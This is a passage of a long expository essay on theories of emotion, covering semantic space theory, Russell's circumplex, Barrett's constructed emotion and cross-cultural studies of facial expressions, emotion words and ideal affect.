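Semantic space theory uses many more dimensions. For *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), Cowen and Keltner collected 2,185 short videos meant to evoke a wide range of emotions, from amusement to horror. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches*, which reanalysed the ratings, reports 853 raters. Some marked which of 34 emotion categories applied to a clip, with 9 to 17 people judging each clip. Others rated the clips on 14 nine-point scales, including valence, arousal and dominance.

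Cowen and Keltner found that the videos reliably produced at least 27 varieties of reported experience. Roughly, awe counts as a separate variety if raters agree on which videos evoke it and no combination of the other categories predicts their choices. The varieties blended gradually into one another, from anxiety to fear to horror to disgust and from calmness to aesthetic appreciation to awe, rather than forming separate clusters.

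They also found that the category labels people gave a clip largely predicted its scores on the 14 scales, but the scales predicted the labels much less well. This directly challenges dimensional theory, because a clip's valence, arousal and dominance do not determine which emotion people say it gives them. Cowen and Keltner (2021) now describe emotions as high-dimensional, categorical and often blended, with more than 25 varieties.

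Barrett and colleagues replied in *Nature of Emotion Categories* (2018) that researchers should look more directly at variation within each category. Two clips that people label "fear" could produce very different experiences, which counting categories does not measure. They also criticized the statistical method, which they thought could only confirm what the researchers already expected, and recommended the standard rule for counting dimensions. Cowen and Keltner answered in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (2018) that their method assumes no particular set of dimensions. They said the standard rule keeps only dimensions that involve more than one category, so it would miss an emotion such as awe if people report it differently from everything else.

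They seem to be right about the rule, but the researchers chose the clips with 34 categories in mind and then offered raters the same 34 labels. So 27 is how many of those labels were distinct from one another in the ratings, and a longer or shorter list might have given a different number. The analysis also combines different people's judgements, so a clip that half the raters call frightening and half call disgusting looks like a blend of the two, even if nobody felt both.

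Researchers can avoid labels by asking only which of three videos is the odd one out. That takes far more judgements than people can practically make, so *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) collected millions of them from two AI models, using 2,180 of the videos. The judgements fitted a space of 30 dimensions, organized mainly by emotion category, although nearly half of the dimensions mixed a category with a scale such as control. The categories did not come from a list of labels, but the models had learned from human writing how people usually talk about emotion, so the result is better evidence about shared emotion concepts than about feelings.

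Han and colleagues found far fewer dimensions using about 1,000 of the same videos, some 150 written stories and more than 10,000 everyday experiences that people reported during the COVID-19 pandemic. For the stories and videos, three dimensions accounted for just over 80% of the variation that the rating scales shared: valence, arousal and one they call generalizability, based on a feature that biologists use to characterize emotion states. For the everyday experiences, they kept four dimensions, including valence and arousal, that together accounted for only 54%. So valence and arousal also appear when people rate their experiences and not just words, but they leave much more unexplained in daily life than in the laboratory.

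The estimates of 3 and 27 dimensions differ partly because the two groups used different methods. Han and colleagues wanted the few dimensions that account for most of the variation, while Cowen and Keltner counted every dimension on which raters reliably agreed, however little it added. After dropping unreliable scales, Han and colleagues also had only 23 left, so their analysis could not have found 27 dimensions. Even the standard tests gave different results for the videos, with 1, 4 or 6 dimensions. Both groups found continuous gradients, which is a more secure finding than either number, and Han and colleagues saw no clear clusters even for the emotions on Ekman's list.

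### Fear and anger on the same spot

The most common objection to Russell's plane is that it puts fear and anger in almost the same place, although people usually want to get away when afraid and attack when angry. In Russell's own data, 21 of his 36 students sorted "angry" under arousal and 22 sorted "afraid" under distress, the neighbouring category. This puts "angry" at about 99 degrees and "afraid" less than 20 degrees further round, so the two words are about 0.3 apart on a circle 2 units across. "Alarmed", at 96.5 degrees, is closer to "angry" than to "afraid". "Angry" and "afraid" also lay close together when students grouped the cards by similarity. Watson and Tellegen's axes don't separate them, because rotating the axes doesn't change the distances between words.

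The plane of pleasantness and arousal is partly right to put fear and anger together. Both are unpleasant and agitated, and in Ekman's experiment with actors and scientists they raised the heart rate by about the same amount. But the plane leaves out how they differ. Dominance accounts for much of the difference, because an angry person usually feels able to act against whatever is in the way and a frightened person usually doesn't. Russell and Mehrabian used their scales to distinguish anger from anxiety as early as 1974.

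The reports Russell's 343 students gave about their day showed a sign of the same gap. When he kept five components instead of two, "angry" and "annoyed" formed their own component, and "afraid" joined "alarmed" and "astonished" in another. He showed that the five components were related and could be placed on a plane much like his circle. But the plane accounted for 70.3% of the variation among them, so anger and fear could still differ in a way it doesn't capture.

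Russell replies that the plane describes core affect, which he never meant to be the whole of an emotion. Core affect is the mix of valence and arousal a person has at any moment, even outside an emotional episode, as in tiredness or a good mood. An episode of anger also involves someone to be angry with, an appraisal of what they did, and some urge or action. Fear and anger could therefore share the same core affect and differ in all these other parts. *Assessments of Acoustic Environments by Emotions*, a review for soundscape research, notes that Russell himself thought his dimensional model was insufficient to explain full emotional episodes. Russell (2003) went further and described fear and anger as concepts from a folk theory passed down from shepherding and farming ancestors, and said these concepts have misled psychologists about what there is to explain.

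This answers the objection but makes dimensional theory much more modest. If valence and arousal are only one ingredient of emotion, Russell's plane can't explain why the same unpleasant agitation is fear on one occasion and anger on another. Barrett, who also treats core affect as an ingredient, thinks learned concepts make the difference.

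## Are emotions constructed from concepts and bodily sensations?

Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, tried to explain how core affect becomes an episode of fear. In his example, Alice is walking in the woods when a bear steps into her path. Her core affect changes from tranquillity to distress. She takes the bear to be the cause, so she now feels distressed about the bear rather than distressed in general. She also judges how dangerous it is, freezes and then runs. At some point she may notice that she is afraid.

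Russell calls identifying the cause of a change in core affect "attribution". People can get the cause wrong because they have no direct access to it. In one experiment he cites, researchers used stimuli that participants could not consciously notice to change their core affect. The change appeared as a mood in some circumstances and as a liking for a drink in others.

Alice notices her fear in a separate step, by comparing what is happening to her with her idea of a typical case. A witness or a scientist could make the same comparison and disagree with her. Russell therefore rejects the idea that Alice ran because she was afraid. Each part of the episode has its own causes, and "fear" names a combination that people recognize, much as "the Big Dipper" names a group of stars that look connected only from Earth. Alice's other fears illustrate this better than the bear does. She squashes a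 spider that she knows is harmless, speeds to the airport when she might miss a flight, and buys bonds when she expects share prices to fall. Russell doubts that these episodes share anything, apart from the label, that other states lack.

Barrett agrees that people have no ready-made fear waiting to be triggered, but she puts the concept at the beginning of the emotional episode rather than the end. In 2006 she still started from affect, which the mind turned into emotion by categorizing it. Barrett and Lida now describe valence and arousal as summaries the brain computes while making sense of its signals, rather than as ingredients of emotion. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, published in 2026, still follows the older version, listing affective sensations among the things that combine to produce an emotion.

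### From a racing heart to fear or excitement

A body that reacts only when its energy or water has run short will often react too late. Barrett therefore thinks a brain's main job is allostasis, which means predicting what the body will need and adjusting the body in advance. In her view, emotions are one result of this process.

1. Her brain reassembles parts of past experiences that resemble this one, such as other walks home at night, her parents' warnings and scenes from films. These supply plans for action, such as walking faster, and the bodily changes that the action would need.
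2. Her brain starts to carry out the plans, so her heart may speed up before she does. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, similarly argue that the reflexes controlling the body's organs follow the brain's predictions.
3. Her brain also predicts how these changes will feel, and checks the prediction against the signals that come back from her body. Sensing the body's internal state in this way is called interoception. If the signals differ from the prediction, the brain can correct its guess.
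4. The pattern of past experience that best fits her body and surroundings gives the sensations their meaning. If that pattern comes from earlier instances of fear, she experiences the pounding in her chest as fear.

In this account, a person's concept of fear is the set of past instances that their brain assembles in a given situation. These instances may share only a goal, such as avoiding harm, and no physical features. Barrett and Lida compare this to a dandelion, which is a weed in a garden, food in a salad and a flower in a bouquet.

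The heart alone can't determine the emotion, because it races in many states. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how the setting can decide. Suppose the brain considers only fear, excitement and calm. Past experience makes each more or less likely in a given place, and the brain then takes the racing heart into account:

*new probability = (earlier probability × chance of a racing heart in that state) / (sum of these products for all three states)*

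The table applies this to the dark street and to an airport, where the same woman is waiting for a friend she hasn't seen for years.

| State | Chance of a racing heart | Dark street: earlier | Dark street: new | Airport: earlier | Airport: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Excitement | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Calm | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

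Fear and excitement are equally likely to make a heart race, so a racing heart doesn't change the odds between them. Fear stays five times as likely as excitement on the street, and excitement stays five times as likely as fear at the airport. The racing heart does make calm very unlikely. If the heart had stayed slow on the dark street, the same calculation would give calm a probability of 0.76 and fear 0.20.

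The calculation leaves out the theory's claims that the brain has no fixed list of emotions to choose from and that its first guess helps to set the heart racing. *A two-tier model of abduction* gives a similar pair of cases, in which the same bodily surge is fear in a dark alley and anger in front of other people. It adds that the brain must be able to switch labels quickly for the person to run or confront someone in time.

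### What the theory predicts

Ekman also expected anger to vary, but around a shared core. Barrett and Lida expect much more variation and no core. Someone might shout, cry, freeze or even laugh in anger, depending on what has worked in similar situations, and the anger might be pleasant or unpleasant. The variation should depend on the situation and the person's goals. Their view also implies that no emotion should have a fixed signature.

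The theory allows the same emotion to come from different brain activity. Biologists call it "degeneracy" when different structures do the same job. Barrett and Lida cite a 2012 paper in which Benjamin Becker and colleagues studied identical twins who both had extensive amygdala damage. One had trouble recognizing frightened faces, as people with such damage usually do, but the other recognized them normally, apparently because other parts of her brain compensated.

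Pooled laboratory studies can't show how much one person's anger varies, because most of them measure each participant only briefly. In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (2020), Katie Hoemann and colleagues, including Barrett, followed people through their daily lives. Participants wore sensors, and the system prompted them to report what they were feeling when their heart activity changed substantially without any movement to explain it. The researchers then sorted each person's bodily measurements into recurring patterns without using the reports. The number and kind of patterns differed from person to person, although some broad patterns recurred across people. The same person could also use different emotion words for the same pattern on different occasions.

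Barrett predicts this variability, and the data come from ordinary life instead of a laboratory. But body sensors don't measure brain activity, which could differ between two episodes with the same heart pattern. Heart activity also changes for reasons unrelated to emotion. The study is therefore good evidence against a simple bodily signature, but it doesn't show that concepts caused the differences between episodes.

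The evidence that emotions depend on concepts is thinner. In 2014 Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and two colleagues tested people who had lost much of their knowledge of word meanings to dementia. These patients could still tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones, but they had trouble telling one unpleasant emotion from another. That fits the theory, as does a finding cited by Barrett and Lida that children can learn a new emotional meaning for a facial movement in as little as 12 minutes. However, *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023) describes an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States, and giving the categories labels did not help. All of these studies test how people recognize or sort emotions, not whether someone without a concept of fear can be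 afraid.

### Infants, animals and electrical stimulation

Infants and animals could provide that test. If fear requires a learned concept, newborns should not have it, and neither should rats unless they can learn a similar concept. Yet newborns appear to respond emotionally. In a classic study that van Heijst and colleagues describe, human infants tasting sweet and bitter liquids made faces very similar to those of 11 other primate species tasting the same liquids.

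Barrett can answer that a baby grimacing at a bitter taste is showing displeasure, which doesn't require a concept of disgust. Most of the other evidence from infants is compatible with this reply, because it shows at most that they can tell positive faces from negative ones. One classic study did find that newborns could distinguish happy, sad and surprised faces, but results in this field vary greatly with the method. But van Heijst and colleagues knew of no study that had tested Barrett's theory on infants, which is a serious gap in the evidence for a theory about how people acquire emotions.

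The dispute over animals is similar. In one experiment, chimpanzees' skin cooled more when they watched videos of other chimpanzees being injected, or of darts and needles, than when they watched chimpanzees threatening vets. The cooling suggests fear, but it also fits unpleasant arousal, which Barrett accepts that most animals have. In *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion*, Barrett objects that researchers who shock a rat and measure its freezing learn about fear only if they have already decided that shocks cause fear and fear causes freezing. This is true, but it also applies to her view. If emotion requires abstract concepts by definition, then researchers have also decided in advance that rats lack fear.

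Panksepp's stimulation experiments are harder to explain if emotions are constructed from concepts and bodily sensations. Stimulating one circuit makes an animal search its surroundings, and stimulating certain sites deep in the brain makes it cry like a young animal separated from its mother. Brain scans of sad people show activity along similar pathways. An animal can't learn a concept from an electric current, so it must already have something that organizes the whole behaviour.

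Barrett replies that such sites control actions, and that calling the actions "fear" or "grief" adds a human interpretation. She also argues that a site's effect depends on the situation. Barrett and Lida cite a 2008 study in which Sheila Reynolds and Kent Berridge injected a drug into a small structure in rats' brains. At some sites, the drug made rats eat in a familiar, quiet place but kick bedding as if at a threat in a bright, noisy one. Other studies show that rats use different circuits to defend themselves against a cat and against a dominant rat.

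These findings are a problem for Panksepp's idea of a single fear system, but they don't show that animals construct fear from concepts. Separate circuits for responding to cats and to rival rats look more like several inherited defence systems. Adolphs, who defines fear by its function, could accept all of this evidence. So Barrett's disagreement with him is partly about whether the activity of such a circuit should be called "fear".

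### Could any result refute the theory?

Barrett groups theories such as Ekman's, Panksepp's and Adolphs's under the name "the classical view" and says this view can't be falsified. Like Siegel and colleagues, she objects that its defenders can explain away any failure to find a signature, for instance by dividing anger into narrower types. Her own theory is open to the same charge. If anger can come with any expression, any heart rate and any pattern of brain activity, no measurement of an angry person can contradict her theory. Even if a pattern did recur, a constructionist could attribute it to similar situations or a shared culture.

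Barrett and Lida reply that bodies and environments limit the variation and that it has a structure researchers can look for. This makes the theory testable in principle, and at least three findings would count against it:

- a pattern of bodily and brain activity that identified fear in people of every culture and in newborns;
- variation that had nothing to do with people's situations or goals;
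- people who lost their emotion concepts but still felt fear and anger as distinct emotions.

But the theory doesn't specify how much variation to expect, so it's hard to tell whether moderate results support it. Ekman's prediction of a distinctive signal for each emotion was easier to disprove, which is partly why the evidence has damaged his theory more.

### Is it a theory of emotion or of feeling?

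Van Heijst and colleagues tried to end the dispute by arguing that basic emotion theory explains emotions and Barrett's theory explains feelings. They defined an emotion as a response to an external event in which the body regulates itself in a way that promotes survival, and a feeling as the mental representation of the bodily changes during an emotion.

They reached this view by sorting the research according to four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about behaviour: how it works, how it develops in an individual, what use it has and how it evolved. In their analysis, basic emotion theorists mainly ask how emotions evolved, while Barrett mainly asks how experiences of emotion arise. Both sides give emotions a similar purpose, which is to guide an animal towards actions that help it survive and thrive.

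In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (May 2025), Barrett and fifteen colleagues rejected the proposal to divide emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings. They wrote that it relies on three misleading simplifications and misrepresents their theory. Barrett had already told Adolphs that a concept of fear prepares the body to act, so on her account the body does not first complete an emotion that a feeling then represents.

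Barrett and her colleagues also argued that the two theories rest on incompatible assumptions and must be evaluated with different methods. A basic emotion theorist looks for what episodes of fear have in common, and tends to treat the differences between them as error or as the effect of something else, such as social rules about showing feelings. Barrett's approach requires researchers to sample many episodes in different situations and study how they vary, as Hoemann's group did.

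van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), in *Beyond right and wrong*, replied that feeling is tied to emotion, as Barrett says, but that an emotion can occur without a feeling. They also agreed to some extent that researchers should be careful about applying human emotion categories to chimpanzees. They suggested that both sides could study particular movements across species. For example, drawing back the lips and the corners of the mouth, as in a human smile, seems to appease others in aggressive encounters in several primate species, including humans.

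This reply doesn't answer Barrett's main objection. Her theory makes testable claims about the heart and the brain, so it isn't only about feelings. But studying movements across species is worthwhile even if the theories can't be reconciled. If the smile has an inherited use in appeasing others during aggressive encounters, its meaning is less flexible than Barrett's theory suggests, although appeasement is not itself an emotion.

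### Concepts without a body

If Barrett is right that emotion and bodily regulation are one process, then a language model lacks an essential part of emotion because it has no body to regulate. It learned its emotion concepts from words, and Barrett thinks words are also important in teaching children theirs. But a person's concept of fear also includes plans for the heart, lungs and muscles, and predictions of how carrying them out will feel. A model can describe a pounding heart accurately, but it has no heart to speed up or to sense. It can also represent how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is without summarizing its own condition. On a strict reading of the theory, then, a model is never afraid, even though it knows about fear.

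How strictly to read the theory depends on how much the body contributes to emotion. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that Barrett's emphasis on interoception conflicts with the evidence on the James–Lange theory, a nineteenth-century view that an emotion is the perception of one's own bodily changes. For example, people with spinal injuries that block much of the feeling from their bodies still report emotions. Barrett can reply that the brain predicts bodily sensations rather than only receiving them, so her theory doesn't require strong signals from the body at every moment. But this reply shifts importance from the body itself to the brain's model of it, which leaves more room for the theory to apply to an artificial system.

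Barrett may accept some of this. According to *大脑如何创造情绪* ("How the Brain Creates Emotions"), an online Chinese summary of her views, she thinks a humanlike artificial agent would need something like a body, though not necessarily a physical one. It would need several systems that it must actively keep in balance. This account is second-hand, but it fits her emphasis on allostasis. By that standard, a robot that had to manage its own battery, temperature and wear would come closer to having emotions than a chat assistant does.

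Russell's account is less definite. He thinks core affect makes an event emotional, and he defines it as a neurophysiological state, so a language model has none. But he also holds that no single component is necessary for an episode to count as fear, because people judge by overall resemblance to a typical case. Someone who saw a model recognize a threat and change its plans could reasonably note a partial resemblance to Alice and the bear.

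## How much do emotions differ between cultures?

If people learn their emotion concepts from those around them, as Barrett believes, then people who grow up in different societies should differ in the emotions they recognize, and perhaps in the emotions they have. If evolution gave humans a few emotions, each with its own signals, as Ekman believes, then someone who has never met a foreigner should still recognize a foreigner's frightened face. Dimensional theories require only that people everywhere can tell pleasant from unpleasant and agitated from calm.

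### Faces among the Fore

By the late 1960s Ekman had found that people in several countries, including Japan and Brazil, largely agreed on which emotion word matched each photographed face. But they might have learned the expressions from the same films and magazines, so he and Wallace Friesen studied the Fore of Papua New Guinea, many of whom had little contact with the outside world.

Early results were mixed. Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces figures from a 1969 paper in which people chose a word for each face. Of the Fore participants who answered in their own language, 82% chose the expected word for the happy face and 54% for the frightened one. But 56% called the sad face angry, and 45% called the surprised face frightened.

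In Ekman and Friesen's 1971 study, each participant heard a short story and picked the photograph of a face that fitted it. In the fear story, someone sits alone and unarmed in a house while a wild pig stands in the doorway. Adults chose from three photographs, so guessing would have been right about 33% of the time.

| Story | Adults who chose the expected face |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 86–100% |
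| Anger | 82–87% |
| Sadness | 69–87% |
| Disgust | 77–89% |
| Surprise | 65–71% |
| Fear, with no surprised face to choose | 64–87% |
| Fear, with a surprised face to choose | 28–52% |

Each range covers scores from trials with different sets of wrong faces. The results are strong, apart from the confusion of fear with surprise. Children scored between 76% and 100%, but they chose from only two faces, so they did not necessarily do better than the adults.

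*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, reports that Ekman also asked Fore people to show what their faces would look like if, for example, their child had died, and that American viewers recognized these poses with high accuracy. Ekman and Friesen's own account made an exception for fear and surprise, the two emotions that the Fore had confused. Ekman's group nonetheless considered the question of universal expressions "conclusively settled" in their *Final Technical Report* (1972).

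### Did the stories supply the answers?

The happiness story is the weakest evidence. None of the other faces was clearly pleasant, so someone who could only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones would have scored almost perfectly. The anger story was a harder test because anger and fear share almost the same spot on Russell's plane. Among 31 adults who chose from an angry, a frightened and a sad face, 87% picked the angry one, so they must have used something besides valence and arousal. However, one version of the story mentioned that the person was about to fight, and a scowl may just look like what people do before a fight.

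Critics object more generally that such experiments give participants the emotion concept. Lisa Feldman Barrett writes on her website that Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time, but that the evidence for universal expressions disappears if researchers change the experiment slightly. Defenders can point to Carroll Izard, who let people describe the faces in their own words. According to Ekman (1993), they still agreed across cultures about most emotions. But Izard's participants came from literate societies, where they could have learned the expressions from the same sources.

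A forum post, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, argues that each side favours a test that the other side's theory is likely to fail. Telling participants a story about anger may teach them the concept, so their success on the test is weak evidence against Barrett. People asked to sort photographs without guidance may group them by something other than emotion, so a failure to sort by emotion is weak evidence against Ekman.

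Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, compared how people sorted faces with and without emotion words. They analysed data from 54 Himba, semi-nomadic herders in remote north-western Namibia, and 67 visitors to a science museum in Boston. Each participant was asked to sort 36 photographs of six African Americans posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face into piles in which everyone felt the same emotion. Half of each group also heard six words, such as "anger" and "fear" or their translations, which the experimenters kept repeating.

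Without emotion words to sort by, the Americans made clear groups of smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces, but mixed the sad faces with the disgusted ones. The Himba made separate groups of smiling and wide-eyed faces and mostly kept the neutral ones together, but did not separate the angry, sad and disgusted faces. To describe their piles, the Himba used an average of 2.4 words for actions, such as laughing or looking at something, and 0.8 for emotions, while the Americans used 0.8 for actions and 4.5 for emotions.

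When they heard the emotion words, the Americans separated all six expressions. The Himba still formed only two clear groups, the smiling and the wide-eyed faces. Gendron and colleagues conclude that emotion words shape what people see in a face, and the American results support this. The evidence from the Himba is weaker. A separate score for how consistently people grouped matching expressions rose only from 54% to 59% when both cultures heard the words, a difference that could be due to chance.

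The Himba did group the smiling faces together and the wide-eyed faces together, which could mean that happiness and fear have universal signals. But the smiles were the only pleasant faces in the set and the wide-eyed faces were the most agitated, so sorting by valence and arousal would produce the same piles. The poses also came from Western emotion categories, so if Himba people make a different face when angry, the study shows only that the Western pose isn't universal.

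### A frightened face that looks like a threat

In the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, many adolescents matched a supposedly universal expression of fear, a gasping face with wide eyes and an open mouth, to anger and threat. In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) showed 36 adolescents six photographed faces and asked which person felt a given emotion. The adolescents could also answer that none fitted or that they didn't know. All 36 chose the smile for happiness, 53% chose the pouting face for sadness, 39% chose the gasping face for fear and 22% chose the wrinkled nose for disgust. For anger, 56% chose the gasping face and only 6% chose the scowl. When the researchers asked another 36 adolescents about social motives instead of emotions, 69% chose the gasping face as the threat.

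Crivelli and colleagues had not expected this, so they ran a second study that avoided translating emotion words. They asked 58 Trobriand and 58 Spanish adolescents which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% the scowl, and the answers from two distant islands were almost identical. The Spaniards chose the scowl most often, at 47%.

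This is better evidence against universal signals than the Himba sorting, because the Trobrianders agreed with one another on a different answer. It doesn't show that they make a gasping face when they attack, though Crivelli and colleagues cite observations of similar threatening faces in other societies, as in Maori war dances. They also note that Westerners may see a gasping face as a threat if they know the person has been provoked. The study used still photographs of white people, and adults might answer differently from the adolescents it tested.

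Research in other small societies supports both sides. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception. The Hadza still gather much of their food in the wild, so they are a relevant test of the claim that expressions evolved among hunter-gatherers. But according to *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* (2026), isolated communities in Burkina Faso and Fiji reliably recognized the expression of pride, though at somewhat lower rates than Westerners.

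Lower scores may reflect differences in how people interpret faces rather than in the faces they make. *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* (2025) found that Dutch participants judged the expressions of both groups better than Chinese participants did. If each culture had its own facial dialect, the Chinese participants should have done better with Chinese faces. The study suggests that Westerners are more likely to think a person's appearance reveals their feelings. The Himba preference for action words could have a similar cause.

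### Expressions in six million videos

All these experiments used posed faces or asked for judgements. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes a way to study expressions in everyday life, using six million public videos from 144 countries. Human raters labelled facial expressions in a set of clips, and a neural network learned from their labels to recognize 16 expressions. Other networks identified the context, such as a wedding or a sporting event. The researchers could then measure how strongly each expression went with each context in each of 12 world regions.

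Faces that raters associate with awe appeared more often in videos with fireworks, amusement with practical jokes, and triumph with sport. Correlating the full sets of associations between regions showed that they were 70% preserved, and neighbouring regions were more alike than distant ones. For half the videos, neural networks identified the context only from the title and other text, so the faces could not influence how the context was classified.

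The 70% measures how well the associations between expressions and contexts are preserved across regions, not how many people make the same face at fireworks. If an awed face appeared in 2% of ordinary videos and 3% of fireworks videos in every region, the association would be perfectly preserved even though 97% of the fireworks videos contained no such face. The videos also don't show what people felt. The findings cover people with cameras and internet access, who may have learned from one another how to react, so they can't separate the effects of evolution from those of global culture as well as the studies of isolated societies can. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) accordingly limits its claim to "the modern world".

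*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found 28 patterns of facial movement that were reliably associated with particular emotion concepts in at least one of six countries. People in all six gave 12 of them the same meaning, including anger, fear, boredom and pain. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, people in Japan, North America and Europe produced 45,231 reactions to 2,185 videos. Their reports of what they felt had 21 dimensions in common, and many facial movements differed in strength in Japan but accompanied similar experiences. Ekman expected such differences and explained them by "display rules", which Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Facial Expressions* describes as rules we learn about when, how and to whom to show emotion. Gendron and colleagues argue that display rules can't explain why hearing a few words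 should change how Americans sort faces.

### One word for two feelings

People in all these studies answer in words, and emotion words may not mean the same thing in different languages. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *The Meaning of Emotion* (2019) describes a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson, Kristen Lindquist and colleagues that compared 2,474 spoken languages. They looked for colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. Russian, for instance, uses one everyday word for "hand" and "arm". Speakers tend to use the same word for things they see as related, so if many languages had one word for both anger and envy, that would be evidence that their speakers see the two as similar.

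1. For each of 24 emotion concepts, the researchers looked up the word in each language and noted which other concepts it covered. A Persian word, for example, means both grief and regret, while a word in Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, means both grief and anxiety.
2. They built a network for each of 20 language families, linking two concepts more strongly the more often languages in the family gave them one word.
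3. They compared the networks to see which concepts clustered together.

The clusters varied greatly between language families. Anxiety was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai family, which includes Thai, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic family, which includes Vietnamese. Anger clustered with envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, and with hate and pride in the Austronesian languages of the Pacific and South-East Asia. Families that were geographically closer had more similar networks, as we would expect if people pass on ideas about emotion through trade, conquest and migration.

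Yet every language family mainly separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and then activated states from calm ones. Jackson and colleagues suggest this is because valence and activation reflect bodily systems all humans use to stay alive. The first distinction also has a practical explanation, since a word that could mean either joy or grief would often leave a listener unsure whether to congratulate or console the speaker.

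Colexification, the use of one word for two concepts, is indirect evidence of how emotions differ between cultures. Russian has one word for hand and arm, but its speakers can tell them apart, and Persian speakers, who have one word for grief and regret, may likewise feel them as different emotions. The study also relied on word lists that translate each language into a common set of concepts, which can hide meanings that have no equivalent on the list.

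More recent studies of fewer languages find a similar mixture of similarity and difference. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) found that English, Polish and French differed less in how their words expressed valence than in how they expressed arousal and dominance. *Are Expressions for Music Emotions the Same Across Cultures?* (2025) found that terms for energetic, positive music grouped together across cultures, while terms for quieter music varied more, with Brazilian and Korean terms dividing into calm and sad groups.

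Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Nuances in Emotion Perception Across 15 African Languages*, found that anger often appeared with disgust, and fear with sadness, in social media posts and headlines. They thought these pairings might be universal, but they counted the pairs across all the languages together, so a few languages could account for them. Their comparisons between languages are also uncertain. They classed 66% of the isiXhosa texts as positive but only 15% of the isiZulu texts, although the languages are closely related. A difference that large probably comes partly from how the texts were chosen, and the researchers acknowledge that the data were not collected for such comparisons.

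### How people want to feel

Even if people everywhere have the same emotions, they may not want the same ones. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes "actual affect", how people feel, from "ideal affect", how they would like to feel. *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Knutson and Fung, 2006) compared European Americans, Asian Americans and Hong Kong Chinese. After controlling for actual affect, it found that both American groups valued excitement and similar states more than the Hong Kong Chinese did. The Hong Kong Chinese and the Asian Americans valued calm more than the European Americans did. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) note that Chinese Americans take part in both American and Chinese culture, which would explain why they share a preference with each group.

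Other laboratories have found similar differences, including with Korean and Japanese participants, although Tsai (2017) notes in *Ideal affect in daily life* that average ratings vary between studies. People seem to learn the ideals early. Dave (2026) reports that American media, including children's storybooks, contain more open-mouthed, excited smiles and fewer closed-mouthed, calm ones than Chinese media. Societies that put the group first don't all prefer calm. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?* reports that Latin Americans value excitement over calm because lively displays help build relationships in Latin America, whereas they can harm relationships in East Asia.

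These findings use valence and arousal to describe what people want, and assume that the scales mean the same thing everywhere. *Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions* gives some reason to doubt this, because students in Hong Kong and the Netherlands differed considerably in how positive and how arousing they considered the same 23 emotions. Part of the difference may come from translation, but a researcher who assumes that "excitement" or "contentment" has a fixed position on Russell's plane will misplace it for some people.

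### Emotions that a society names, and those it doesn't

Anthropologists study emotion by living with people for months or years and learning how they talk about their feelings. Robert Levy, a psychiatrist turned anthropologist, worked in Tahiti in the 1960s. In *Tahitians* (1973), he reported that people there had dozens of words for kinds of anger and elaborate ideas about its dangers, but no word that clearly meant sadness. A man whose partner and child had left him looked sad to Levy, but the man said he was tired or unwell and attributed this to illness. Levy called anger in Tahiti "hypercognized", meaning that people knew a great deal about it, and sadness "hypocognized", meaning that they knew little about it.

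Catherine Lutz spent the late 1970s on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll with a few hundred inhabitants. Her book *Unnatural Emotions* (1988) explains several emotion words that resist translation:

- *fago* combines compassion, love and sadness, and people feel it for someone who is ill, in need or about to leave;
- *song* is anger that is justified because someone has broken a rule, and it should make the offender afraid;
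- *ker* is happiness or excitement, which people regard with suspicion because a person full of it may neglect others.

*Fago* combines love, which English speakers would call pleasant, with sadness, which they would call unpleasant. This is a problem for the finding that all language families separate pleasant from unpleasant. Other cultures have similar concepts. *The relational ground of emotion* (2026) describes *umbilini*, the isiXhosa word for an unease felt in the internal organs that people treat as a source of knowledge. Anxiety questionnaires don't measure whether people treat unease this way.

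The psychologist Batja Mesquita argues in *Between Us* (2022) that these differences go beyond vocabulary. She writes that Western Europeans and North Americans tend to think of emotions as private states inside a person, while many others think of them as happening between people. In 2013 Michael Boiger, Mesquita and colleagues asked 163 American and Japanese students how often various situations occurred. The Americans considered a situation more common the more anger it caused and less common the more shame it caused. The Japanese showed the reverse pattern. So a culture may influence how often people feel an emotion by making the situations that cause it more or less common.

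Ethnography gives a fuller picture of emotional life than a photograph test, but it depends on one observer's translations. Levy's claim that the man was sad is an interpretation, because the man didn't think he was sad.

### Was the man in Tahiti sad?

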